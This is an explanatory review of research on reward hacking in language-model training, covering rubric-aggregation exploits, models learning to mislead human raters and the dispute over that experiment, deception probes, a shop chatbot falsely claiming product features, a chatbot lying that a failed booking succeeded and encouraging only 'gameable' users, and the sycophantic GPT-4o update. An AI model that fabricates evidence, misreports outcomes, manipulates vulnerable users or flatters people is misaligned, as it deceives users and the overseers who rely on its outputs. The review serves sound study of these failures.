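This explanation warrants caution because it rests on correlations. Mahmoud and colleagues did not try the obvious experiment of giving faults more weight and retraining the model. They also trained only one model for each combination of subject and judge, so they can't say how much the results vary between runs.

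The judges without the rubric also had criteria. They were told to rate conciseness and relevance, pay special attention to factual errors, and score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter answer with none. These are sensible priorities for medical advice, but they are also almost exactly the qualities that the training rubric neglected. Judges with other instructions might have penalized the longer answers less. The decline also depends on the questions. On HealthBench conversations, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24.

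### When easy criteria make up for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the same reversal but attributes much of it to how rewards add up the criteria. Suppose a parent asks about a baby with a fever, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. One requires the answer to say clearly that the baby needs urgent care, and the other nine require easier things, such as a reminder about fluids. An answer that meets those nine but misses the urgent one scores 90%. If the policy often gets the difficult decision wrong, it can raise its score more easily by adding simple advice than by improving that decision.

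Qwen3-4B, a small open model, seems to have exploited omissions in the medical rubrics that researchers used to train it. The researchers measured "coverage," its score on detailed rubrics like those in training, and "appropriateness," its score on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether a referral to emergency care is clear. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever," the trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. In another answer, the advice to call 911 came after more than 2,000 characters of other material.

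The incentive to exploit the scorer was visible before any training. The researchers edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming one more item from the rubric, without discussing it, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer with both changes could therefore score well above the original.

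They then kept the wording of every criterion and changed only how the reward combined the criteria. In one version, they put the criteria into a few groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met everything in it. If the fever rubric had two groups of five, an answer that missed the urgent criterion would lose half the score instead of a tenth. In another version, the judge read the whole list and gave a single score. The researchers' own method, ProRubric, rewrites each group as one requirement and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the credit for that requirement.

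| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but recovered almost none of the lost appropriateness, so length alone did not explain the loss. A drift penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning much.

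These results show that adding up the criterion scores causes some of the harm, but they don't rule out Mahmoud and colleagues' explanation. Even the best method in the table left appropriateness 17 points below the original model's. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, and its answers were still more than three times as long as the original model's. The two explanations are also compatible. No criterion penalises irrelevant advice, so the model can add it without losing points, and because the reward is a sum, the points gained this way can make up for those lost by omitting advice that matters. The version with one overall score is also hard to interpret, because a judge that reads the whole list may apply other standards for a good answer as well as the listed criteria.

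The damage varied by subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but it rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers found that naming items without discussing them raised scores a lot in medicine but hardly at all in science, where a criterion might require a particular derivation. They do not know why writing improved.

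Their comparisons without a rubric also show the risk of relying on model judges. In medicine, two judges from different companies both preferred the original model to the one trained on summed criteria. In science, one judge preferred the original model in 1.2% of pairs and the other in 90.3%. At least one of them must be very poor at judging the quality of scientific answers, yet a study using only one judge would have reached a confident conclusion whichever it used.

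### Accurate scores that add up badly

A total score can mislead even when each score in it is accurate and one of them measures the most important quality. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on mathematics problems with three equally weighted rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and keeping to a length limit. Within five training steps, the model had begun to write short, neatly formatted wrong answers, and its total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while its accuracy reward fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

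Format and length are much easier to get right than mathematics, so most of the early gains in reward came from them. As short answers became more common, fewer of the model's attempts were correct, so training had fewer correct answers to reinforce. Yuan and colleagues got better results by raising the weight of whichever reward was lagging. On three sets of mathematics problems, one model averaged 56% before training, 38% after training with fixed equal weights and 61% after training with their method.

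In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with only two rewards, one for correctness and one for answers under 200 tokens. They asked a model for the remainder when 46⁹²⁵ is divided by 21. After training on correctness alone, the model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. After training on the sum of the two rewards, it gave the wrong answer, 1, in eight tokens. A short guess reliably earns the point for length, while a long attempt earns a point only if it is correct. They also prove, in a simplified mathematical model of training, that the policy ends up favouring the easier reward even if it starts out favouring the harder one.

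Lowering the weight on brevity only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one size of model failed for another. Rewarding brevity only when the answer was correct worked better. One model solved 22% of problems within four attempts when the two rewards were added together, and 58% when the brevity reward was conditional on correctness. With the conditional reward, its answers were also 44% shorter than those of a model trained on correctness alone. The method requires one score that developers can trust, which is easier to find in mathematics than in medical advice.

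## The experiment on models that mislead human raters, and the dispute over it

Wen and colleagues tested whether training can mislead the people who might catch a faulty automated score by reading the outputs. They trained small language models on rewards meant to imitate human judgment, then paid 45 people to judge outputs from before and after the training. The raters approved more of the outputs from after training, although hardly any more of them were correct.

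The study appeared in 2025 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Later that year, three researchers who had re-run part of it argued that faults in the training code explain much of the result.

### Intended and unintended sophistry

Sophistry here means convincing people that a wrong answer is right. Most earlier researchers who studied misleading models had created them deliberately. One team told a model in its prompt to deceive people subtly. Another fine-tuned "sleeper agents", models that write flawed code whenever a particular trigger appears in the prompt. Wen and colleagues call this intended sophistry. Unintended sophistry comes from training that nobody designed to produce it. Both terms refer to the developers' intentions, not to what the model is trying to do.

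Unintended reward hacking was already familiar, but mostly in forms that anyone could spot. In one well-known case, a boat in a computer game earned points by circling and repeatedly hitting the same target. A model that learned to write summaries by maximising an automatic score produced barely readable text.

Researchers who deliberately train a model to deceive can show that it can be made to mislead, but not whether ordinary training would ever have this effect. Wen and colleagues wrote that they studied sophistry that "naturally emerges from standard, innocuous practices". Much of the study's importance depends on whether that description is true, and the later dispute is mostly about this question.

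### The tasks and the training rewards

The reading task used questions about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. Each question originally had four answers, and Wen and colleagues kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy had to choose one and argue for it. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had settled which answer was correct.

In the programming task, the policy wrote Python programs to solve difficult algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem.

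The policy for the reading task was Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fine-tuned on 531 examples of answers with arguments. The policy for the programming task was DeepSeek-Coder, fine-tuned on 2,148 programs. Both had 7 billion parameters, and reinforcement learning started from these fine-tuned models.

Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two different reward models. The "task-specific" one was trained on judgments that people had made earlier, without a time limit, of answers and arguments about such passages. The "general" one was trained on 38,716 votes from the public website Chatbot Arena.

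For programming, nobody had collected enough human verdicts to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues used the rule about the two simplest tests instead. The simplest tests were the two that the most attempts by the initial model passed.

Letting two easy tests stand for all of them is a clear case of the synecdoche assumption. But the rule imitated the raters in the pilot study, who had avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. Wen and colleagues later checked the rule against the raters' verdicts in the main experiment and found a correlation of 0.59, only slightly below the 0.63 between one rater and another. Correctness, as measured by the full set of tests, correlated with the raters' verdicts at only 0.49.

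The rule is still a simulation of human feedback, because no reward model learned it from people. If raters in another project tested programs more thoroughly, such a rule would exaggerate how much they miss.

### The raters

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues recruited 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, through the freelancing site Upwork. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The researchers had hired more people but dropped those who did badly in a practice round, for example by agreeing blindly with the model's arguments or submitting what looked like a chatbot's verdict.

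The reading raters saw the passage, the question, the two options and the model's argument, but had only three minutes to decide. Most people would need about a quarter of an hour to read a passage of 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, so the raters could do little more than search it for the relevant part. The programming raters had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. No rater judged the same question twice, and none knew which model had written an output.

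Raters stated how confident they were that an output was correct, choosing 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. Only answers above 50% counted as approval, so unsure raters who chose 50% counted as not approving. Pay for the programming task strongly favoured confident answers. A correct verdict earned $9 at full confidence and $4 at moderate confidence, a wrong one earned $1 and $2 respectively, and choosing 50% earned $2. A rater who thought the odds were even would therefore expect $5 for claiming certainty, $3 for claiming moderate confidence and $2 for admitting doubt. Wen and colleagues chose these amounts to discourage raters from answering 50%, and they warn against treating the confidence figures as real probabilities. The pay scheme was the same for both models, so it does not explain a difference between them.

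### More approval and more mistakes

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, while the raters' verdicts changed much more. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that discusses the experiment, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points in the general reading setting. On a sample of 250 questions, a fall of that size could easily be chance.

| Setting | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Raters' error rate, before and after training | False positive rate, before and after training |
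|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The false positive rate covers only questions that both the initial and the trained model got wrong. This makes the comparison fairer, because otherwise the trained model might look more convincing only because it failed on questions that were harder to judge. It also makes the sample small. Wen and colleagues chose 200 of the 250 questions in each setting so that both models got about half of them right and both got the other half wrong. Each false positive rate is therefore based on about 100 questions, and a rise of 24 points means that raters accepted about 24 more wrong answers.

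In the task-specific reading setting, raters ended up wrong 58.5% of the time on a question with two possible answers, which is worse than chance. The figures also suggest that they did not simply become more trusting. If correctness stayed the same, the rise in the error rate is the extra wrong answers they approved plus the extra right answers they failed to approve, and the rise in approval is the first minus the second. The error rate rose by 15.6 points and approval by 6.0, so raters approved extra wrong answers amounting to about 10.8% of all answers and failed to approve extra right ones amounting to about 4.8%. In programming, the error rate rose by 14.4 points and approval by 14.3, so nearly all the new mistakes were wrong programs that raters accepted.

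In the reading task, raters also more often called a wrong answer right with 100% confidence. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly in judgments made with 75% confidence, perhaps because the raters knew the problems were hard and hesitated to declare any program free of bugs.

### How the outputs misled people

Both the initial and the trained reading models invented evidence, but the trained model did it more convincingly. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which anyone can read for free. The initial model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. The trained model argued for the same wrong answer with what looked like quotations, including named researchers and estimates of how many billions the British and American economies would gain. The rater agreed, citing the statistics.

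Real quotations could mislead too. One question was whether the Belphins, characters in a science-fiction story, were robots or an alien race, and both models gave the wrong answer, aliens. The initial model's rater noticed that its quotation was irrelevant. The trained model quoted passages about coming from beyond the stars, and its rater thought they settled the question. Checking that the quotations were in the story would not have helped, because the evidence against the answer was elsewhere in it.

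The trained model's arguments were also more consistent. The initial model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made the mistake obvious. This happened less often after training, and the remaining faults were subtler, such as a cause that did not lead to the claimed effect.

In the programming task, wrong programs from the initial model usually failed the first test a rater tried, while wrong programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests the rater tried. For one problem, the initial model's program passed 58.1% of the full set of tests and the trained model's passed only 32.6%, but raters rejected the initial model's program and accepted the trained model's. The initial model's program had a clear structure, so its rater could see that it left out a condition. The trained model's program was tangled, and its rater gave up reading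 it and wrote three tests, all of which the program passed.

The trained model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions (small named pieces that each do one job), more branching, and fewer of the mistakes that experienced programmers look for first. For a problem about giving change in a cinema queue, the initial model's program looked up the two previous customers without checking that they existed, and the rater noticed this immediately. The trained model's program included that check and passed five of the rater's tests, but it was still wrong.

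Wen and colleagues say that the trained model may have learned to predict and exploit the tests people write. A less dramatic explanation also fits the results. Training rewarded programs that work on simple inputs, so the model got better at writing them, and such programs pass any simple test, whoever writes it. On this account the model did improve modestly, and the raters' mistake was to treat that improvement as evidence about difficult inputs.

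### Checks on the raters and a run with the true reward

A few easily misled raters could have produced these averages, so Wen and colleagues compared each rater's error rate on the two models. The rate was higher on the trained model for 71% of raters in the task-specific reading setting, 76% in the general reading setting and 90% in programming. The programming result is statistically the weakest (p = 0.049) because there were only ten raters.

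Raters might also have tried less hard with the trained model's outputs. In programming they seem to have tried slightly harder, spending 558 seconds on each program, compared with 540 for the other model, and writing slightly more tests with more variety. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models, which is weaker evidence of equal effort because the time limit could have hidden a difference.

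In the most informative check, a separate run rewarded the policy only for choosing the right answer or passing every test, and raters judged a random 160 of the 250 questions. This time correctness rose, approval rose only slightly or even fell, and the false positive rate increased much less than before. The reading model got no reward for its arguments, which were generally unconvincing and left many raters unsure. In programming, raters became more confident, and their confidence better matched whether the programs were correct.

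This control shows that reinforcement learning does not make every model's mistakes more persuasive, and that the training code could improve a model when the reward was right. The flaws in the ordinary rewards therefore mattered, but the control does not show whether they came from human judgment or from how the researchers built the rewards.

### A probe that caught planted deception

A tool that examines the inside of the model might catch convincing mistakes that people miss. A probe is a small classifier applied to a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text. Anthropic had found that a very simple probe could catch sleeper agents. Researchers build it by recording the activations for a question such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" followed by "yes", then by "no". The difference between the two sets of activations gives a direction, and the probe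 scores new outputs by how far their activations lie along it.

The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3% on programs from a sleeper agent. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random bad example above a random good one, so 50% is no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues built a similar probe from the question "Are you a helpful AI?", replaced the simple direction with a small neural network and tried many settings. Even the best version did little better than guessing on the outputs of their own trained model. They conclude that a method's success at catching planted deception is a poor guide to whether it will catch unintended deception.

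A plausible explanation for the difference is that a sleeper agent switches between good and bad behaviour depending on a trigger. Anthropic found that the activations clearly showed whether a prompt would set off the bad behaviour. The model trained by Wen and colleagues had no trigger and wrote every program in the same way, and some were wrong.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make a useful comparison with animals in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A stick insect cannot help fooling predators, because evolution shaped its body that way. A dog that whines at the door may have learned only that whining gets it into the garden. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent believe. The model in the experiment could mislead raters without resembling the poker player. If it resembled the stick insect, there would be no knowing deception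 for a probe to detect.

But the failed probe does not prove this. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, interprets the result more cautiously, as a failure of the probe to transfer from one task to another, and points out that the model might still represent its mistakes in a way this probe missed. Probes have improved a lot since, but the recent ones in *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) aim to detect statements that a model believes to be false, so they would miss a wrong program that the model did not know was wrong.

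### The missing stories

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on the experiment by testing whether feedback from AI models would have the same effect as feedback from people. They ended up publishing a critique, *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, on 1 December 2025, and presented it at ICLR in 2026.

They began with the general reading setting and reproduced its training result, in which the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then found that each of their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, in about 98% of its answers. The initial model that Wen and colleagues had released also favored one letter, choosing B 88.5% of the time. A model that always chooses B is right about half the time if the correct answers are evenly mixed, so its accuracy alone would look unremarkable.

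A likely cause is that the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, before giving it to the policy, although Llama 2 could have taken 4,096. Chandna and colleagues used GPT-4o to check whether the shortened stories still contained enough information to answer the questions, and it classified 86–88% of them as insufficient. For those questions, the policy could only guess or rely on hints in the wording, and then make up an argument for its answer.

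The reward model could not penalise this because it scored each argument without the story, using only the question, the two options and the argument. The task-specific reward model was also trained without the stories, so it could learn only what arguments for correct answers tend to sound like, not which arguments were true to the stories.

Chandna and colleagues complain that the original paper does not mention any of this. That is slightly too strong, because a table in its appendix leaves the passage out of the reward model's inputs. But the table also leaves it out of the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a reader would probably have taken the omission for shorthand.

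They then fixed the general reading setting. They gave the whole story to both the policy and the reward model, which meant replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which accepts much longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering instead of afterwards, and rewrote the reward model's instructions to emphasise evidence. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% before training to 72% after, along with the reward. In the original experiment, accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

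The repair changed several things at once. For example, the new prompts describe a system that marks each quotation as verified or unverified, and the reward model's prompt includes an instruction not to trust the unverified ones. This directly guards against invented evidence, one of the main ways the original model had misled people.

To separate the causes, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but again shortened the stories for the policy and withheld them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full stories were responsible for most of the improvement. They say the reward hacking had disappeared in this run, because they count a run as reward hacking only if the reward rises and accuracy falls, and accuracy did not fall. This is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that the missing text was entirely responsible for the reward hacking, since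 the text was missing in this run too.

The definition also makes the contrast look sharper than it is, because the original fall in accuracy was tiny. Training has still failed if the reward rises while accuracy stays near 50%, and one would expect that result if the policy were learning only to sound convincing.

### What the challenge did not test

Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. They argue that a policy has to exploit the reward model before it can exploit people, so preventing the first should prevent the second. This argument is reasonable but incomplete, because a model can become more accurate overall while its remaining mistakes become more convincing. After the repair, 28% of the answers were still wrong, and no human raters judged them.

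Even so, the repair would probably leave people better off. Suppose raters were as easily fooled as in the original experiment, with the false positive rate rising from 46.7% to 70.2%. Before training, 51% of answers were wrong, so wrong answers that raters accepted would have made up about 24% of all answers. After training, they would make up about 20%, because far fewer answers would be wrong, even though each mistake would be harder to catch.

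They also did not run a repaired version of the task-specific reading setting, though they see no reason why that setting would be free of the same faults. Their computing budget was small, and each run with full stories needed eight powerful graphics processors for about three days.

Chandna and colleagues looked for similar faults in the programming task and found milder ones. The experiment's code cut off the problem description in about a third of cases and limited the policy's programs to 384 tokens. The limit might have encouraged dense code, which is harder to read. When the description was cut off, the policy might also have written complicated programs to cover conditions it could not see. Chandna and colleagues did not train a policy with these faults fixed, and said they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect.

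They object that this experiment provides little evidence about how often, or how strongly, optimising for human approval leads models to mislead in competent training. They do not dispute that it creates an incentive to do so.

### The reply

Wen and colleagues replied in a statement that Chandna and colleagues published with their December 2025 post. They said the reward models were flawed by design, because they wanted to know what happens when supervision is flawed, and that they had not prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the policy to deceive people. They still consider the deception of the raters unintended because the reward model's flaws differ from those of real raters. They added that intention is a matter of degree and that people might reasonably draw the line elsewhere.

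On the shortened stories, they said that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software. The leading companies may have enough computing power to avoid it, but many others do not.

The researchers said it was realistic to leave the story out of the reward model's input. They argued that people with limited time cannot check every answer against a long story, and that a reward model without the story is in a similar position. Earlier experiments had also used judges who could not read the whole text.

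Chandna and colleagues had already objected that the judges in those experiments had other help. Some heard two sides debate the answer, and a tool checked whether quotations were genuine. A reward model with neither the story nor such help can score an argument only on whether it sounds right.

The reply is hard to reconcile with the paper's original description of its practices as standard, which suggested that the supervision had no unusual limits. An experiment with deliberately limited supervision can be good science, but the paper needs to state the limits. Common software defaults may well cut inputs short, but a developer who noticed that this had made most questions unanswerable would still treat it as something to fix.

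### What survives in each setting

The human results still hold in all three settings, since nobody has found a fault in the rating study itself. People accepted more wrong outputs from the trained models, even when they had the passage or could run the program. The dispute has changed how much we can infer from those results about ordinary human-feedback training.

The evidence is weakest in the general reading setting. When the policy and the reward model could both use the story, training made the policy much more accurate. The original result now seems to describe what happens when the policy cannot know the answer and the reward model cannot check it.

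The task-specific setting had the same faults and was slightly worse, because its reward model was also trained without the stories. It would be unwise to generalize from the rise in its false positive rate, from 41.0% to 65.1%, until the experiment is rerun with the faults fixed.

One result complicates the critics' account of both reading settings. Correctness rose in the control run with the true reward. If that run used the same shortened stories, the policy must have found some clue to the right answers. The questions that were still answerable may have been enough, or the wording of the options may have hinted at the answers. In that case, the shortened stories may not have forced the policy to rely entirely on persuasion.

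The programming setting holds up best against the criticism. About two-thirds of the problem descriptions were complete, and the researchers chose the crude reward deliberately, described it openly in the paper, and checked it against real raters. The finding that the trained model's programs were less readable is doubtful because of the length limit. A simpler explanation for the rise in wrong approvals, which does not depend on readability, is that both the training and the raters relied on easy tests. The experiment was still small, with ten raters, and it used a rule instead of a learned reward model.

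### Whether the missing source text is a bug

The two missing texts should be judged differently. Cutting the policy's story was a bug, because it removed the honest way to earn the reward. A policy that cannot find the right answer has little to learn except how to argue. It is like setting a hospital a four-hour target after removing most of its doctors, then concluding from the falsified records that targets cause fraud.

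Withholding the story from the evaluator is different, because evaluators often lack information they need. The customer in the simulated shop of Liang and colleagues could not see the television's features, and the rater in the software example of Lang and colleagues could not see the hidden error message. An experiment on blind spots therefore has to withhold something from the evaluator. But the original version was extreme, because the reward model had no access to the story, while the human raters had three minutes to search it. Withholding a 5,000-token story is also hard to justify today, since a judge model can read it in seconds. The condition is more realistic for evidence that is hard to obtain or does not exist yet.

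The experiments so far cannot separate the two faults, because every run in the general reading setting either kept both or repaired both.

| | Reward model received the story | Reward model did not receive the story |
|---|---|---|
| Policy received the whole story | Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% | Not tested |
| Policy received a shortened story | Not tested | Accuracy stayed near 50% |

The top right-hand cell matters most for the synecdoche assumption. There the policy could find the right answer, but the evaluator would have to judge it by how the argument sounded. If true answers are easier to argue for than false ones, accuracy would still rise, and an evaluator with a serious blind spot could train a fairly truthful model. If approval rose but accuracy did not, the claim about unintended sophistry would no longer depend on results from a policy that was not given the evidence.

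## Other evidence that approval can rise without accuracy

The re-run experiment did not test the case where the policy has all the evidence and the evaluator has none. Liang and colleagues' simulated shop comes close to this case, because the chatbot knew every product's features and the customer could see at most the prices.

### A chatbot that knows more than its customers

In training, another language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer. It decided whether to buy something and then picked the better of two conversations. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these comparisons to train each of two small models, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They scored each outcome −1 if the product lacked the feature the customer needed, 0 if the customer bought nothing, and otherwise up to 1, with a maximum of 1 for the cheapest suitable product. After one training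 run, the average satisfaction rating was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average outcome score was −0.71.

In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined what the same trained models told customers. They took the cheapest product in each scenario and varied the information the chatbot had about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often the Llama 3 chatbot claimed that the product had that feature.

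| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Missing evidence can't explain this result, though it might explain the one in the disputed reading task. The chatbot had the product's details, and when those details ruled the feature out, it still made a false claim about two-thirds of the time.

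Training might have confused the model about the products, so the researchers also asked it directly, as a multiple-choice question, whether each product had the feature. They took the probability it gave to "yes" as its belief, and calculated

index = 1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between these beliefs and the model's claims to customers. The index is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs exactly and 1 if they are unrelated. (A consistent liar would also score 0, because the lies would still depend on the beliefs.) They call it the Bullshit Index, after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's use of the word for speech that is indifferent to truth. Training raised it by 0.285. The model seems to have kept most of its knowledge of the products while its claims came to depend on that knowledge much less. The probability of one word is a rough measure of belief, as the researchers acknowledge.

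They also counted four kinds of misleading language in the shop and in answers to two sets of questions that the models had not trained on. One set covers 100 other advisory roles, such as selling a car, and the other covers politics.

| Kind of language | Increase in the shop | Increase in other advisory roles | Increase on political questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty rhetoric | 39.8% | 9.4% | 6.1% |
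| Selective truths ("paltering") | 57.8% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Vague wording ("weasel words") | 26.8% | 9.9% | 9.8% |
| Unverified claims | 55.6% | 9.4% | 4.2% |

More than 80% of answers in the shop now received the top rating of 5, an increase of 48%.

One customer wanted a vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Before training, the chatbot recommended the cheapest model known to have one, at $302. After training, it recommended a $268 model that "may meet your requirement", praising the price and bagless design without mentioning that the filter type was unspecified. Selective truths like this did the most harm. An answer containing one was associated with a purchase worth 0.49 less before training and 0.89 less after. Vague wording became more common after training but was no longer associated with a significant loss to customers.

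Models also did most of the evaluating. OpenAI's o3-mini decided which answers contained each kind of misleading language, and 1,200 people checked a sample covering 30 scenarios. The people barely agreed with one another (0.03 to 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), though o3-mini matched their majority verdict 70–90% of the time. The counts of empty rhetoric and vague wording are therefore rather uncertain. The counts of false claims about features are more reliable because the researchers knew which features each product had.

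Liang and colleagues tested the shop chatbot with 200 real people, each of whom shopped with one of two versions. One version was trained on ratings that simulated customers gave right after the conversation, and the other on ratings they gave after finding out whether the product met their needs. Participants liked both about equally at first, rating them 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Once they had learned what they had bought, the first chatbot's rating dropped to 2.65, while the second's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the product, was 64% for the first and 23% for the second. The study shows that two systems can earn similar initial approval from people while one serves them far worse. It does not show that training raised approval, because participants did not try the original, untrained chatbot.

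### Users and paid raters

A shop's customers are more like an AI's users than like the paid raters in most human-feedback training. A paid rater follows instructions, can be tested on questions with known answers, and loses nothing if an answer is wrong. Users have money, health or pride at stake, so they have more reason to care about accuracy, and they often know things about their own situation that no rater could. But they may also be hoping for a particular answer. Companies still have good reasons to train on users' feedback, since it is free and comes from the people they want to please.

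Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in four settings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). In one, a user asked the chatbot to book a flight, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users tended to give poor ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but started to talk users out of travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

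In another setting, users described a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs. The researchers made only 2% of these users "gameable", meaning they rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from background details and encouraged only them. Encouraging everyone would have lost it the approval of the other 98%. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with people to please them) and toxic language were no different from the original model's. An average over typical users would not have shown the problem, much as a hospital's average waiting time can hide the few patients who wait all night.

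Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. A user's messages do contain information about the user, which would make user feedback easier to exploit. The experiment shows that training can produce misleading outputs when the feedback rewards them. But the simulated users rewarded them because of instructions the researchers wrote, so the experiment can't show how many real users would do the same.

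### Love reactions at Meta

Meta has tried this kind of training on real users, who can add a heart, called a "Love" reaction, to its chatbot's replies. About one in a thousand replies received one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these reactions and combined it with reward models for helpfulness and safety. They then compared three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, each on at least a million user prompts.

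| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain was about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The replies became more cheerful, and both versions trained on hearts asked roughly half as many follow-up questions and said goodbye more often. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart, because people tend to leave one at the end of a pleasant conversation. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing.

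Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to still be using the chatbot in their second week. That correlation came from ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show that users will come back if the chatbot says goodbye to them more often.

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on paid raters' comparisons. Its fall therefore shows that users' approval and the predicted approval of paid raters can move in opposite directions. It does not show that the answers became less accurate. The paper's summary describes the 28% gain as "maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score.

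### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a more serious problem with feedback of this kind. It released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, and began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

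The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, including those of the model's behaviour, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers who talked to the model thought it felt slightly off, though they did not specifically report sycophancy. None of the evaluations that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems. The company released the update because users had responded well, and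 later called this the wrong decision.

This case clearly fails the omission condition. OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave already discouraged sycophancy, so avoiding it was part of α, the company's priorities, but the release process didn't measure it. OpenAI also let users' approval outweigh the testers' unease. Testing with more users would not have helped much, because people often like being agreed with. A direct test for sycophancy might have helped, and OpenAI said it would add one.

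The case has weaknesses as evidence. OpenAI was explaining its own mistake, called its account of the causes an early assessment, and published no figures. The update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the thumbs-up signal contributed. OpenAI also didn't say in its account whether the model got more facts wrong. But the public was using the model and the approval came from real people, so this is stronger evidence about commercial training than any of the simulations.

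### What users rate highly

More recently, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the chatbot might distort users' beliefs, make moral judgments for them or take over their personal decisions. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Even in the riskier conversations, Claude seldom made things up. It usually agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, for example that people were secretly watching them.

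The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than the baseline.

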